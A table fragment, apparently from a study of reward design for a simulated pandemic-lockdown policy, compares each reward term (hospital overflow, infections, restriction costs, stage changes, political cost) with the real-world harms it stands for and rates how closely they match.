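| Hospital overflow (original reward) | Penalty for each patient above ten beds | Austin's 5% limit on the risk of exceeding intensive-care capacity | Similar aim, but far too many beds |
| Infections (later reward) | Same penalty for every infection | Deaths, life-years and long-term illness | Partial; ignores differences in risk |
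| Restrictions | One fixed cost per day at each stage | Lost output, income and schooling, which build up and outlast the lockdown | Weak |
| Economic harm from illness | None | Absence from work and voluntary caution | Missing |
| Changes of stage | Small penalty per move | Waiting periods, advance notice and public confusion | Right direction, but too lenient |
| Political cost (later true reward) | Penalty for strict measures without visible illness | Public support, which rose after the first lockdowns and varied later | Weak |
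| Vaccines and better treatment | None | Protection for people who avoid infection long enough | Missing |
| Distribution of losses | One total for the town | Unequal losses by age, health, job and income, partly offset by payments | Missing |
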